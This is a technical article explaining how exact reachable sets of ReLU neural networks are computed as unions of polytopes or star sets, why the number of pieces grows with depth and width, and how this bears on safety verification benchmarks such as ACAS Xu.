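# Why exact reachable sets of ReLU networks grow with depth and width, and how polyhedral tools contain the growth

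## Reachable sets, polyhedra and ReLU networks

A neural network is a function that passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers to produce another list. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and then usually applies a nonlinear function to every entry. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's reachable set is the set of all outputs it can produce from a given set of inputs. Engineers care about this set when they want a network to control something dangerous, because a finite number of test runs cannot cover infinitely many inputs.

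The reachable set of a ReLU network can be described exactly as a finite union of polyhedra, which are bodies with flat sides. The number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Most remedies reduce either the number of polyhedra or the computation each one requires, but not both.

### The network and the safety question

Let $y_0$ be the input and let the network have $k$ layers. Then

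$$x_i = W_i\,y_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad y_i = \max(0, x_i) \qquad (i = 1, \dots, k-1),$$

$$y_k = W_k\,y_{k-1} + b_k,$$

where the maximum acts on each entry separately. The layers before the last are the hidden layers. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron, and its value before the maximum, an entry of $x_i$, is its pre-activation. A map of the form $Wy + b$ is affine: linear plus a constant. So a ReLU network alternates affine maps with a step that does nothing except set negative entries to zero.

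Write $f$ for the whole function and $X$ for the set of inputs of interest. The reachable set is

$$R(X) = \{\, f(x) : x \in X \,\}.$$

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, state the safety question as whether $R(X) \cap U$ is empty, where $U$ is a set of unsafe outputs. If it is not empty, some input in $X$ leads to an unsafe output and is a counterexample. They assume that linear inequalities define both $X$ and $U$, which still allows properties such as "the score for turning left is never the lowest". The question is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network.

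### Polytopes, zonotopes and linear programs

A polyhedron is the set of points $x$ that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, $Cx \le d$, so a computer can store it as a finite list even when it contains infinitely many points. This list of inequalities is its H-description (H for half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary). A bounded polyhedron is called a polytope, and it can also be stored as a list of its corners, called its V-description (V for vertex). The polytope consists of all weighted averages of these corners.

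The two descriptions can differ greatly in length. A cube in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ inequalities but $2^n$ corners, so for $n = 50$ it has 100 inequalities and about $10^{15}$ corners. The H-description makes it easy to cut a polytope with a half-space, which only adds a row to $C$, while the V-description makes it easy to apply an affine map, which only means mapping every corner. A ReLU layer requires both operations in turn, so a program that stores plain polytopes keeps converting between the two forms. *NNV* (2020), the paper on a verification tool of that name, lists this conversion among the main drawbacks of the polyhedron method.

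Zonotopes avoid the conversion by being less general. A zonotope is the image of a box under an affine map:

$$Z = \{\, c + G\alpha : \alpha \in [-1,1]^p \,\}.$$

Here $c$ is the centre and the $p$ columns $g_1, \dots, g_p$ of $G$ are the generators. Applying the map $Ax + b$ takes only matrix arithmetic, replacing $c$ by $Ac + b$ and $G$ by $AG$. The largest value of $v \cdot x$ over $Z$ is $v \cdot c + \sum_i |v \cdot g_i|$, attained by setting each entry $\alpha_i$ to $+1$ or $-1$ to match the sign of $v \cdot g_i$. However, every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so a triangle is not a zonotope, and a zonotope cut by a half-space usually stops being one. Star sets remove this limitation by letting $\alpha$ range over an arbitrary polytope instead of a box, and most exact methods use them.

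For general polytopes, the same maximisation has no one-line formula and requires solving a linear program (LP), the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The classic simplex method searches for the solution by moving from corner to neighbouring corner for as long as the value improves. Reachability tools use LPs to check whether a polytope contains any points, and to find the smallest and largest values of a coordinate over the polytope, solving one LP for each.

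### Neurons that can switch and neurons that cannot

A neuron's effect on a set depends on that range. Suppose the pre-activation lies between $\ell$ and $u$ for all inputs in $X$. If $\ell \ge 0$, the neuron is always on and passes its pre-activation through unchanged. If $u \le 0$, it is always off and outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable and acts on $X$ as an affine function. If $\ell < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable. It is on for some inputs and off for others, and it may split the set.

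Instability depends on $X$ as well as on the network, so shrinking the input set can make unstable neurons stable but never the reverse. In practice, whether a verifier treats a neuron as unstable also depends on how tight its bounds are. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) points out that deciding directly whether a neuron is stable is hard, so verifiers work with estimates of $\ell$ and $u$. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) describe in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. It computes the lower bound of a weighted sum by multiplying each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound, then adding the products. For the upper bound, it swaps the two input bounds. The resulting interval always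 contains the true range but is often too wide, so a stable neuron can appear unstable.

Each unstable neuron can be on or off, so $U$ of them give $2^U$ combinations to consider in the worst case. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that stabilising one more neuron halves the worst-case search.

### Why the reachable set is a union of polytopes

The activation pattern of an input is a list with a 1 for each hidden neuron that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. All inputs that share a pattern form an activation region.

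On one activation region the network is affine, and the reason is short. Once the pattern is fixed, the maximum in layer $i$ is no longer a choice. It amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D_i$ with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. So on that region

$$f(x) = W_k D_{k-1}\big(W_{k-1} \cdots D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) \cdots + b_{k-1}\big) + b_k ,$$

a chain of affine maps, which collapses into a single one, $f(x) = Ax + c$. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives this argument in full. The same collapse applies to every neuron inside the network, since its pre-activation is also an affine function of $x$ on the region. The condition "this neuron is on" is then one linear inequality in $x$, and "this neuron is off" is the reverse inequality. An activation region is therefore a convex polyhedron with one inequality per hidden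 neuron, as *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves for networks of any depth. Many of those inequalities may be redundant.

If $X$ is a polytope, its intersection with an activation region is also a polytope, because intersecting only adds inequalities. The network's affine map on that region sends this polytope to another polytope. The regions together cover all of $X$, so $R(X)$ is the union of these images, one for each pattern that occurs in $X$. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, reached the same conclusion layer by layer, showing that a ReLU layer maps a union of polyhedra to a union of polyhedra. A network with $N$ hidden neurons has at most $2^N$ patterns, though most of these usually require contradictory inequalities, so no input produces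 them.

A small network shows all of this at work. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use one with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden layers of three neurons. The first layer computes

$$a = \max(0, x), \quad b = \max(0, y), \quad c = \max(0, -y).$$

The second computes

$$p = \max(0, -a + b - c), \quad q = \max(0, b), \quad r = \max(0, c),$$

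and the output is $p - q + r$. Six neurons allow 64 patterns, but only seven occur. Two of those belong to half-lines where $y = 0$, which leaves five regions with any area:

| Region | Output on it | Piece, for inputs in the square from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x \le 0$, $y \ge 0$ | 0 | the point 0 |
| $x \le 0$, $y \le 0$ | $-y$ | from 0 to 1 |
| $x \ge 0$, $y \le 0$ | $-y$ | from 0 to 1 |
| $0 \le y \le x$ | $-y$ | from −1 to 0 |
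| $0 \le x \le y$ | $-x$ | from −1 to 0 |

(The table includes each boundary in both neighbouring regions, which is harmless because the two formulas agree where a pre-activation is zero.) The reachable set is the interval from −1 to 1, but the method returns it as five heavily overlapping pieces. This is typical, because the method produces one piece for each activation pattern, and the set itself may be much simpler than the list of pieces.

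Three of the five regions share the formula $-y$. Their union is often called a linear region, and here it is not convex because it contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, warn that authors often conflate activation regions with linear regions, and prove that a network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions. Stargalla et al. found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use, so published counts may not be comparable. Activation regions are the natural unit for reachable sets because each one is convex and can be described by a single list of inequalities.

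### Exact sets and over-approximations

An over-approximation is a simpler set that contains the reachable set. If it does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the reachable set, and the network is safe. If it does overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie entirely outside the reachable set.

For example, interval arithmetic on the small network bounds each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 1, hence also $p$, $q$ and $r$, and so bounds the output $p - q + r$ between −1 and 2. If outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe, the analysis raises a false alarm, because the network's actual output never exceeds 1. An output of 2 would need $p = 1$ and $r = 1$ together, but $p = 1$ requires $y = 1$ and $r = 1$ requires $y = -1$. Interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it does not track that both neurons depend on the same $y$. However, the calculation takes only a handful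 of additions and no splitting.

Liu and colleagues sort verification methods by two properties. A sound method never reports that a property is true when it is false. A complete method also never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Over-approximation alone is sound but incomplete. Computing the exact set is both sound and complete if it finishes, but too many pieces can prevent it from finishing.

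A yes-or-no safety question rarely needs the whole reachable set. The best reason to compute it is that it gives every unsafe input, whereas a counterexample search gives one. Each piece of the set comes with its activation region and its map $Ax + c$. The unsafe inputs in that region are those with $Ax + c \in U$, which is again a list of linear inequalities in $x$. Collecting these inputs over all pieces gives the exact set of unsafe inputs as a union of polytopes. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes this use. *BernBRS* (2026) calls the set of all inputs that map into a given target the backward reachable set. In the small network, if outputs of 0.5 or more are unsafe, the pieces give two rectangles that together form the strip $y \le -0.5$ of the square.

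The exact set is also reusable. Computing it requires $X$ and the network but not $U$, so we can use the same pieces to answer any number of questions about the same inputs. A new input set requires a new computation unless it lies inside $X$.

### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Most of the measurements in this field come from one family of small networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises horizontal turns. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty and solved it by dynamic programming, which produced a table of scores for each manoeuvre in each situation. The table took hundreds of gigabytes, and thinning it by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*,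 trained a ReLU network to imitate the thinned table and cut the storage by a factor of about 1000.

The networks imitate the original table imperfectly, which is why they are worth verifying. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early exact solver for ReLU networks, turned them into a benchmark. Seven variables describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory (5 values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (9 values), select one of 45 networks. The other five are the network's inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score determines the advisory, whereas in the original table the highest did. Each network has 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 300 neurons in total, so it has at most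 $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) activation patterns.

*Reluplex* defines ten properties, each a set of inputs together with a condition on the scores. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing in. The distance is between 1500 and 1800 feet, the angle to the intruder is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, the headings are nearly opposite, and both aircraft are fast. The network must not give "clear of conflict" the best (lowest) score, so the unsafe set is the polyhedron where that score is less than or equal to each of the other four. Properties 1 and 2 share an input set, in which the intruder is distant and much slower, so one exact reachable set per network would be enough to check both. Property 1 requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay at or below 1500, and Property 2 requires that it never be the highest of the five.

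Early running times were long, which explains why people kept working on the problem. Property 3 held on all 42 networks to which it applied, after about eight hours of computation in total. Property 1 took four and a half days for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the remaining four. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

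The benchmark is still in use, with results listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), but it is a narrow test. Its networks have only five inputs, while an image classifier has thousands, so it overstates the performance of methods that depend on low input dimension. Satisfying its properties also does not guarantee safe flight. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) object that most of this work checks single decisions of a network, whereas avoiding a collision depends on a whole sequence of decisions and on how the aircraft move in between. They analysed that closed loop and found the compressed system unsafe even with perfect sensors and an intruder that only flies straight.

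## How a ReLU layer splits one set into several

Exact methods push the input set through the network layer by layer and cut it wherever a neuron switches between on and off. A program could also find the exact reachable set by going through all $2^N$ activation patterns of a network with $N$ neurons and keeping those that some input produces, but with 300 neurons it would never finish.

### The polytope method

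Xiang and colleagues set out this procedure for polytopes in 2017. Suppose a polytope $\{y : Ay \le b\}$ enters a layer with $n$ neurons, and let $z = Wy + \theta$ be the vector of pre-activations. The method divides the polytope according to the signs of the entries of $z$:

- Where every entry is positive, the ReLU changes nothing and the output is $z$ itself.
- Where no entry is positive, the output is the zero vector, so this whole part of the polytope shrinks to a single point.
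- The other $2^n - 2$ sign patterns mix neurons that are on with neurons that are off.

For a mixed pattern, let $P$ be its diagonal matrix of ones (neurons on) and zeros (neurons off). The points with this pattern satisfy

$$Ay \le b, \qquad (I-P)(Wy+\theta) \le 0, \qquad P(Wy+\theta) \ge 0.$$

The second condition keeps the pre-activations of the off neurons at or below zero, and the third keeps those of the on neurons at or above zero. On the polytope that these conditions define, the layer acts as the affine map $P(Wy+\theta)$. Multiplying by $P$ sets the coordinates of the off neurons to zero, which flattens the piece, so a polygon can become a line segment or a point. The paper's final formulas for mixed patterns omit $P$, although its derivation includes it. An implementation without $P$ would return outputs with negative entries.

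Each resulting polytope enters the next layer, which may split it again. Xiang and colleagues ran the method on a randomly generated network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, starting from a cube. The number of polytopes rose from 20 after the first layer to 1250 after the last. To check the result, they ran the network on 8000 grid points, and every output fell inside the computed set.

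The 49 hidden neurons allow $2^{49}$ patterns (about $6 \times 10^{14}$), so 1250 is a tiny fraction. However, the method checks all $2^7 = 128$ sign patterns of a layer for every polytope that enters it, to find which ones give empty sets. A layer of 50 neurons, as in ACAS Xu, has about $10^{15}$ sign patterns.

### One neuron at a time

Tran, Musau and colleagues, in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, get rid of this loop by treating the neurons of a layer one after another. After the affine map, the program does the following for each neuron $i$ and each current set $S$ of pre-activation vectors:

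1. Find the smallest value $\ell$ and the largest value $u$ of $z_i$ over $S$.
2. If $\ell \ge 0$, leave $S$ alone.
3. If $u \le 0$, set the coordinate $z_i$ to zero throughout $S$.
4. If $\ell < 0 < u$, cut $S$ along $z_i = 0$. Keep the half with $z_i \ge 0$ as it is, set $z_i$ to zero throughout the other half, and pass both on to the next neuron.

After the last neuron, every set goes through the next layer's affine map and the process repeats. The program cuts a set only if it has points on both sides of the hyperplane where the neuron's input is zero, so it never creates a set for an activation pattern that no input can produce. The order of the neurons within a layer changes the intermediate sets but not the layer's output.

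With plain polytopes, the program would still have to convert every piece between its H- and V-descriptions at every layer.

### Star sets

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this conversion by storing each piece as a star set:

$$S = \{\, c + G\alpha : C\alpha \le d \,\}.$$

As in a zonotope, $c$ is the centre. The columns of $G$ are now called basis vectors, and the condition $C\alpha \le d$ is the predicate. Any polytope can be written this way, with $c = 0$, the identity matrix as $G$, and the polytope's own inequalities as the predicate. With this choice, $\alpha$ is the network's input at the start of the computation.

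For the affine map $Wx + b$, substitute $x = c + G\alpha$:

$$W(c + G\alpha) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)\alpha.$$

The result is a star set with centre $Wc + b$ and basis $WG$. The predicate does not change.

The same substitution handles the intersection with a half-space $h^\top x \le g$, which becomes

$$(h^\top G)\,\alpha \le g - h^\top c.$$

This is one more inequality on $\alpha$, so the program adds a row to $C$ and an entry to $d$ without changing the centre or basis.

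Setting $z_i$ to zero means replacing the $i$-th entry of $c$ and the $i$-th row of $G$ with zeros. (VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, in the NNV tool's documentation, has "column" instead of "row", but zeroing a column would remove a basis vector from every coordinate.) The remaining tasks, checking whether a star set is empty and finding the range of $z_i$, are LPs. The set is empty exactly when no $\alpha$ satisfies the predicate, and the range comes from minimising and maximising $c_i + G_i\alpha$ subject to the predicate, where $G_i$ is the $i$-th row of $G$.

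None of these operations changes the length of $\alpha$. In ACAS Xu a hidden layer has 50 neurons, so the sets there contain 50-dimensional vectors, but the inequalities describing them still involve only five unknowns. Since $\alpha$ remains the original input throughout, the predicate of a finished star set describes an activation region within $X$, and the star's centre and basis give the network's affine map on that region.

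### Other layers

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) applies the same scheme to image networks, using star sets whose centre and basis vectors are images. Convolution, average pooling and batch normalisation are all affine, so they never split a set.

Max pooling can also split a set. It replaces each small window of pixels with the largest value in the window, so the program has to cut the set whenever more than one pixel could be the largest. In one of the paper's examples, a pixel has the value $4 + \alpha$ with $-2 \le \alpha \le 2$, and the largest other pixel in the window has the value 3. The set splits at $\alpha = -1$, where the two values are equal. A window of four pixels can produce four pieces, compared with two for a ReLU neuron.

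*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) covers the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small positive factor instead of replacing them with zero. The leaky ReLU cuts the set in the same place as the ReLU, but shrinks the negative part in one direction instead of flattening it.

### The tree of paths

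Bak and colleagues view the possible paths through a network as a tree. The root is the input set, and each level represents one neuron. A node has two children if that neuron is unstable and one if it is stable. The path from the root to a leaf fixes the sign of every neuron, so each leaf holds the piece for one activation pattern.

A neuron that is unstable over all of $X$ may be stable on the smaller set at some node, where it causes no split. This is one reason real trees have far fewer leaves than the worst case.

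The leaves depend on the network and the input set, not on the program that searches the tree. For Property 9 of ACAS Xu, Bak and colleagues' tool and the original NNV implementation both counted 338,600 paths, although they search in different orders and test neurons differently.

Bak and colleagues include the points with $z_i = 0$ in both halves of a cut, and they cut a set only when it has points strictly on both sides. Patterns that occur only along a boundary therefore get no leaf. For example, the six-neuron network of Stargalla and colleagues has seven patterns, but its tree has only five leaves, one for each region with nonzero area.

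### The worst case

In the worst case, the tree has $2^N$ leaves for $N$ neurons. Tran and colleagues prove this by noting that each neuron turns each star set into at most two, so a layer with $n$ neurons multiplies the number of sets by at most $2^n$. Multiplying these factors over all layers gives $2^N$. The polytope method has the same worst-case bound, so star sets reduce the computation needed for each piece but not the number of pieces.

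The number of inequalities that define a single piece grows much more slowly than the number of pieces. Each of the $N$ neurons cuts a piece at most once, and a cut adds one inequality to each half. If the input set has $p$ inequalities, a piece therefore has at most $N + p$.

Checking safety then requires at most $2^N$ LPs, one per piece, to see whether the piece intersects the unsafe set. If $s$ inequalities define the unsafe set, each LP has at most $N + p + s$ inequalities. For Property 3 of ACAS Xu, $N$ is 300, $p$ is 10 (an upper and a lower bound for each input) and $s$ is 4, so each LP has at most 314 inequalities in five unknowns. Each LP is small, but there could be as many as $2^{300}$ of them.

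A single layer of $n$ ReLU neurons can split a set into as many as $2^n$ pieces. For example, if each neuron receives a different input coordinate and the input set is the box $[-1,1]^n$, the layer divides it into $2^n$ smaller boxes. A network with two or more hidden layers and $N$ neurons in total always produces fewer than $2^N$ pieces, because all inputs that switch off every neuron in the first layer reach the second layer as the same point, which cannot be split further. Tighter bounds account for the network's width and depth.

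Even far fewer than $2^N$ pieces can be too many. NNV still offers the exact star method, but *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes it as often infeasible for high-dimensional systems or very large networks.

### A worked example with seven pieces

A network with three neurons is enough to show the whole process. Let the input set be the square $[-1,1]^2$. The first layer computes

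$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2),$$

and the second layer has a single neuron, whose value is also the output:

$$y = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - 1).$$

The initial star set has centre $(0,0)$, the identity matrix as its basis, and four inequalities, $-1 \le \alpha_1 \le 1$ and $-1 \le \alpha_2 \le 1$. The first affine map leaves the inequalities alone and changes the basis to

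$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In terms of the pre-activations $(z_1, z_2)$, the square has become a diamond with corners $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(-2,0)$ and $(0,-2)$.

Over the diamond, the first neuron's input $z_1$ ranges from −2 to 2, so the neuron is unstable and the program cuts the diamond along $z_1 = 0$. The right half gains the inequality $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 0$ and is otherwise unchanged. The left half gains $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 0$, and the program zeros the first row of its basis, which flattens this half onto the vertical segment from $(0,-2)$ to $(0,2)$.

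**Second neuron.** On both sets $z_2$ ranges from −2 to 2, so the program cuts both. The resulting four sets correspond to the four triangles into which the diagonals divide the input square:

- On the right triangle, where $x_1 \ge |x_2|$, both neurons are on. Its image is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$.
- On the top triangle only $h_1$ is on. Its image is the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$.
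- On the bottom triangle only $h_2$ is on. Its image is the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(0,2)$.
- On the left triangle both are off, and its image is the point $(0,0)$.

The images already overlap. Both segments are edges of the first image, and the point is one of its corners.

**Third neuron.** Its pre-activation, $h_1 + h_2 - 1$, is $2x_1 - 1$ on the right triangle, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ on the top one and $x_1 - x_2 - 1$ on the bottom one. Each of these ranges from −1 to 1, so the program cuts all three triangles. On the left triangle the pre-activation is −1 everywhere, and there is nothing to cut. The final list has seven pieces:

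| Triangle | Third neuron | Condition added by the last cut | Output | Piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | $x_1 \ge 1/2$ | $2x_1 - 1$ | from 0 to 1 |
| Right | off | $x_1 \le 1/2$ | 0 | the point 0 |
| Top | on | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | from 0 to 1 |
| Top | off | $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | 0 | the point 0 |
| Bottom | on | $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$ | $x_1 - x_2 - 1$ | from 0 to 1 |
| Bottom | off | $x_1 - x_2 \le 1$ | 0 | the point 0 |
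| Left | off | none | 0 | the point 0 |

Three neurons allow eight on/off patterns, but only seven occur. The pattern with the first two neurons off and the third on is impossible because it would require −1 to be positive.

The star set in the first row has centre −1 and basis $(2, 0)$ before the last ReLU, so its pre-activation is $-1 + 2\alpha_1$. Its predicate has the maximum number of inequalities, $N + p = 3 + 4 = 7$, with four from the square and one from each neuron. Three of them are redundant, because the region is a trapezoid with corners $(1/2, \pm 1/2)$ and $(1, \pm 1)$.

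### A simple set with a long description

The reachable set in this example is the interval from 0 to 1, which a single star set with two inequalities could represent. The algorithm instead returns three copies of the interval and four copies of the point 0.

The duplicates arise because the algorithm processes each branch of the tree separately and never compares the results. This independence lets a program run the branches on different processor cores. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes a network's exact behaviour as a union of polyhedra in a larger space, with coordinates for the inputs, all the neurons and the outputs. In that space, the seven pieces of the example meet only at their boundaries, because they come from different parts of the square. They coincide only when the input and neuron coordinates are dropped.

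The polytope algorithm of Tran, Musau and colleagues removes some duplicates by checking after each cut whether the flattened half lies inside the other half, and deleting it if so. In the example, the first cut flattens the left half of the diamond onto an edge of the right half, so the algorithm deletes it. The second cut again produces an edge of the remaining set, and the third produces the point 0, which already belongs to the interval. The algorithm deletes these too, which leaves one piece instead of seven. The check can miss duplicates because it compares only the two halves of the same cut. The star set algorithm has no such check.

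Deleting duplicates also discards the record of which inputs led to them. Suppose that outputs of 0.5 or more are unsafe in the example. The single remaining piece comes from the right triangle, and its predicate gives the unsafe inputs there, those with $x_1 \ge 3/4$. The input $(0.7, 0.9)$ lies in the top triangle and produces an output of 0.6, so it is also unsafe, but the remaining piece's predicate does not include it. The full list of seven pieces gives all three unsafe regions.

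Tran and colleagues used their star sets in this way on one ACAS Xu network, with the inputs of Property 3 and an unsafe set they chose themselves. Of the 421 pieces, 60 reached the unsafe set, and the predicates of those 60 together described every unsafe input. Duplicate pieces add unnecessary work if we only need to know whether the network is safe, but we have to keep them to find every unsafe input.

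## The most pieces a given width and depth can produce

A network with $N$ neurons can produce at most $2^N$ pieces, but it usually can't reach this limit because the neurons all respond to the same few inputs and so can't switch independently. A tighter limit accounts for the number of inputs and the width of each layer. For a network the size of ACAS Xu, it lowers the maximum from about $10^{90}$ to between $10^{32}$ and $10^{38}$, which is still far too many pieces to list.

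The region counts in this section are maxima over all possible weights, and trained networks have far fewer regions. The network has $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$.

### One layer: counting cells between hyperplanes

A neuron in the first layer switches on or off at the hyperplane $w \cdot x + b = 0$, which is a point on a line, a line in a plane, or a plane in three-dimensional space. The activation regions of a one-layer network are the cells into which its $n$ hyperplanes divide the input space. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven cells, although three neurons have eight possible on/off patterns.

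Let $r(n,d)$ be the largest possible number of cells, and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The $n$-th hyperplane splits some of the existing cells in two and misses the others. To count the cells it splits, look at the new hyperplane as a space of its own, with $d-1$ dimensions. The $n-1$ earlier hyperplanes cross it and cut it into at most $r(n-1,d-1)$ patches. Each patch lies inside one old cell and splits that cell in two. Therefore

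$$r(n,d) = r(n-1,d) + r(n-1,d-1), \qquad r(0,d) = r(n,0) = 1.$$

In the plane, the $n$-th line crosses $n-1$ earlier lines, which divide it into $n$ segments, so it adds $n$ cells. The count runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 11. In general the solution is

$$r(n,d) = \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j},$$

where $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ things out of $n$. It satisfies the recursion because $\binom{n-1}{j} + \binom{n-1}{j-1} = \binom{n}{j}$. The hyperplanes reach this maximum when they are in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them meet in exactly one point and no $d+1$ share a point. Random weights almost always satisfy this condition, so over the whole input space nearly every one-layer network has the maximum number of regions. (A bounded input set may miss many of them.)

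The formula is much older than the study of ReLU networks. *Using activation histograms to bound the number of affine regions* (Hinz, 2021) credits it to Ludwig Schläfli, *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) attributes it to a 1943 result by R. C. Buck, and most papers on neural networks cite Thomas Zaslavsky's 1975 work.

When $n \le d$, the sum equals $2^n$ and every pattern can occur. Once the neurons far outnumber the inputs, the sum grows roughly like $n^d/d!$, which is polynomial in $n$. With five inputs, doubling the width then multiplies the sum by about 32. A single layer of 300 neurons on five inputs has at most 19,918,128,986 regions.

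### Later layers cut along bent hyperplanes

A neuron in a later layer also switches where its pre-activation is zero, but that pre-activation is only piecewise affine in the input. The set of inputs where it is zero is called a bent hyperplane. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines this set as a preimage, namely all the inputs that the earlier layers map into the neuron's flat boundary in the space of the previous layer's outputs. Within one activation region of the earlier layers, those layers compute a single affine map, so the bent hyperplane is flat there. It bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron, because that neuron switches and the affine map changes.

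A bent hyperplane can close up on itself or split into separate parts. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018) give an example with one input in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. The first layer computes $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, 1-x)$, and the second has one neuron with pre-activation $4a + 2b - 3$. This equals $-2x-1$ for $x$ below 0 and $2x-1$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. It is zero at both $x = -1/2$ and $x = 1/2$, so one neuron cuts the line in two places. The three neurons produce five regions, whereas three neurons in a single layer can produce at most four.

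The recursion for flat hyperplanes also applies to neurons in deeper layers. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that adding a neuron to the last layer raises the number of regions by the number of flat patches in its boundary. In their example, three first-layer neurons cut the plane into seven regions. The boundary of a second-layer neuron then forms a closed ring of six segments around the middle region, one in each of the other six, which raises the total to 13. A fourth straight line would cross at most four regions, for a total of at most 11.

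A straight line misses some regions because it cannot turn, but a bent line can cross them all, limited only to cutting each region at most once. This is how depth turns polynomial growth in the number of regions into exponential growth.

### The tent map

The simplest network that doubles its pieces at every layer computes the tent map,

$$T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12).$$

On the interval $[0,1]$, the tent map rises linearly from 0 to 1 at $x = 1/2$ and then falls linearly back to 0. It needs one hidden layer of two neurons. If their outputs are $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, x-\tfrac12)$, the map equals $2a - 4b$. Applying the map twice takes a second hidden layer, which computes $\max(0, 2a-4b)$ and $\max(0, 2a-4b-\tfrac12)$. The sum $2a - 4b$ takes no extra neurons because its coefficients are part of the second layer's weights.

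As $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, $T(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so $T(T(x))$ traces a complete tent. As $x$ goes from 1/2 to 1, $T(x)$ falls back to 0 and $T(T(x))$ traces a second tent. The function therefore has four pieces after two layers, eight after three and $2^L$ after $L$, with slopes of $\pm 2^L$. A single layer with the same $2L$ neurons produces at most $2L+1$ pieces. For $L = 20$, 40 neurons produce 1,048,576 pieces when arranged in 20 layers and at most 41 in a single layer.

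On $[0,1]$ the first neuron of every layer is stable, since its pre-activation is never negative. The second neuron is unstable and cuts every existing piece in half. The $L$ unstable neurons therefore realise all $2^L$ combinations of active and inactive states, and an exact method avoids no splits through neurons becoming stable deeper in the tree. The output is also as redundant as it could be, because all $2^L$ output pieces are the same interval, $[0,1]$.

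For one input, Serra and colleagues settled the maximum exactly. If every layer has at least three neurons, it is $\prod_l (n_l + 1)$. The tent map falls short of $n+1$ pieces per layer because both its neurons are off to the left of 0. The network sends that whole half-line to a single point, which no later layer can split. The remedy is to turn one neuron round, so that at least one neuron is on everywhere. Their recipe for three neurons gives

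$$g(x) = 5 - \max(0, 5-7x) - \tfrac{21}{2}\max(0, x-\tfrac17) + 7\max(0, x-\tfrac37),$$

which takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 at $x = 0, \tfrac17, \tfrac37, \tfrac57, 1$. Three neurons thus produce four slopes, each covering the whole of $[0,1]$, and $L$ such layers produce $4^L$ regions there.

### Folding in several dimensions

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extended this idea to any number of inputs. They describe a layer as folding its input space so that different parts land on top of each other. A cut made by a later layer then appears in every one of those parts, just as one snip through a folded sheet of paper leaves several holes.

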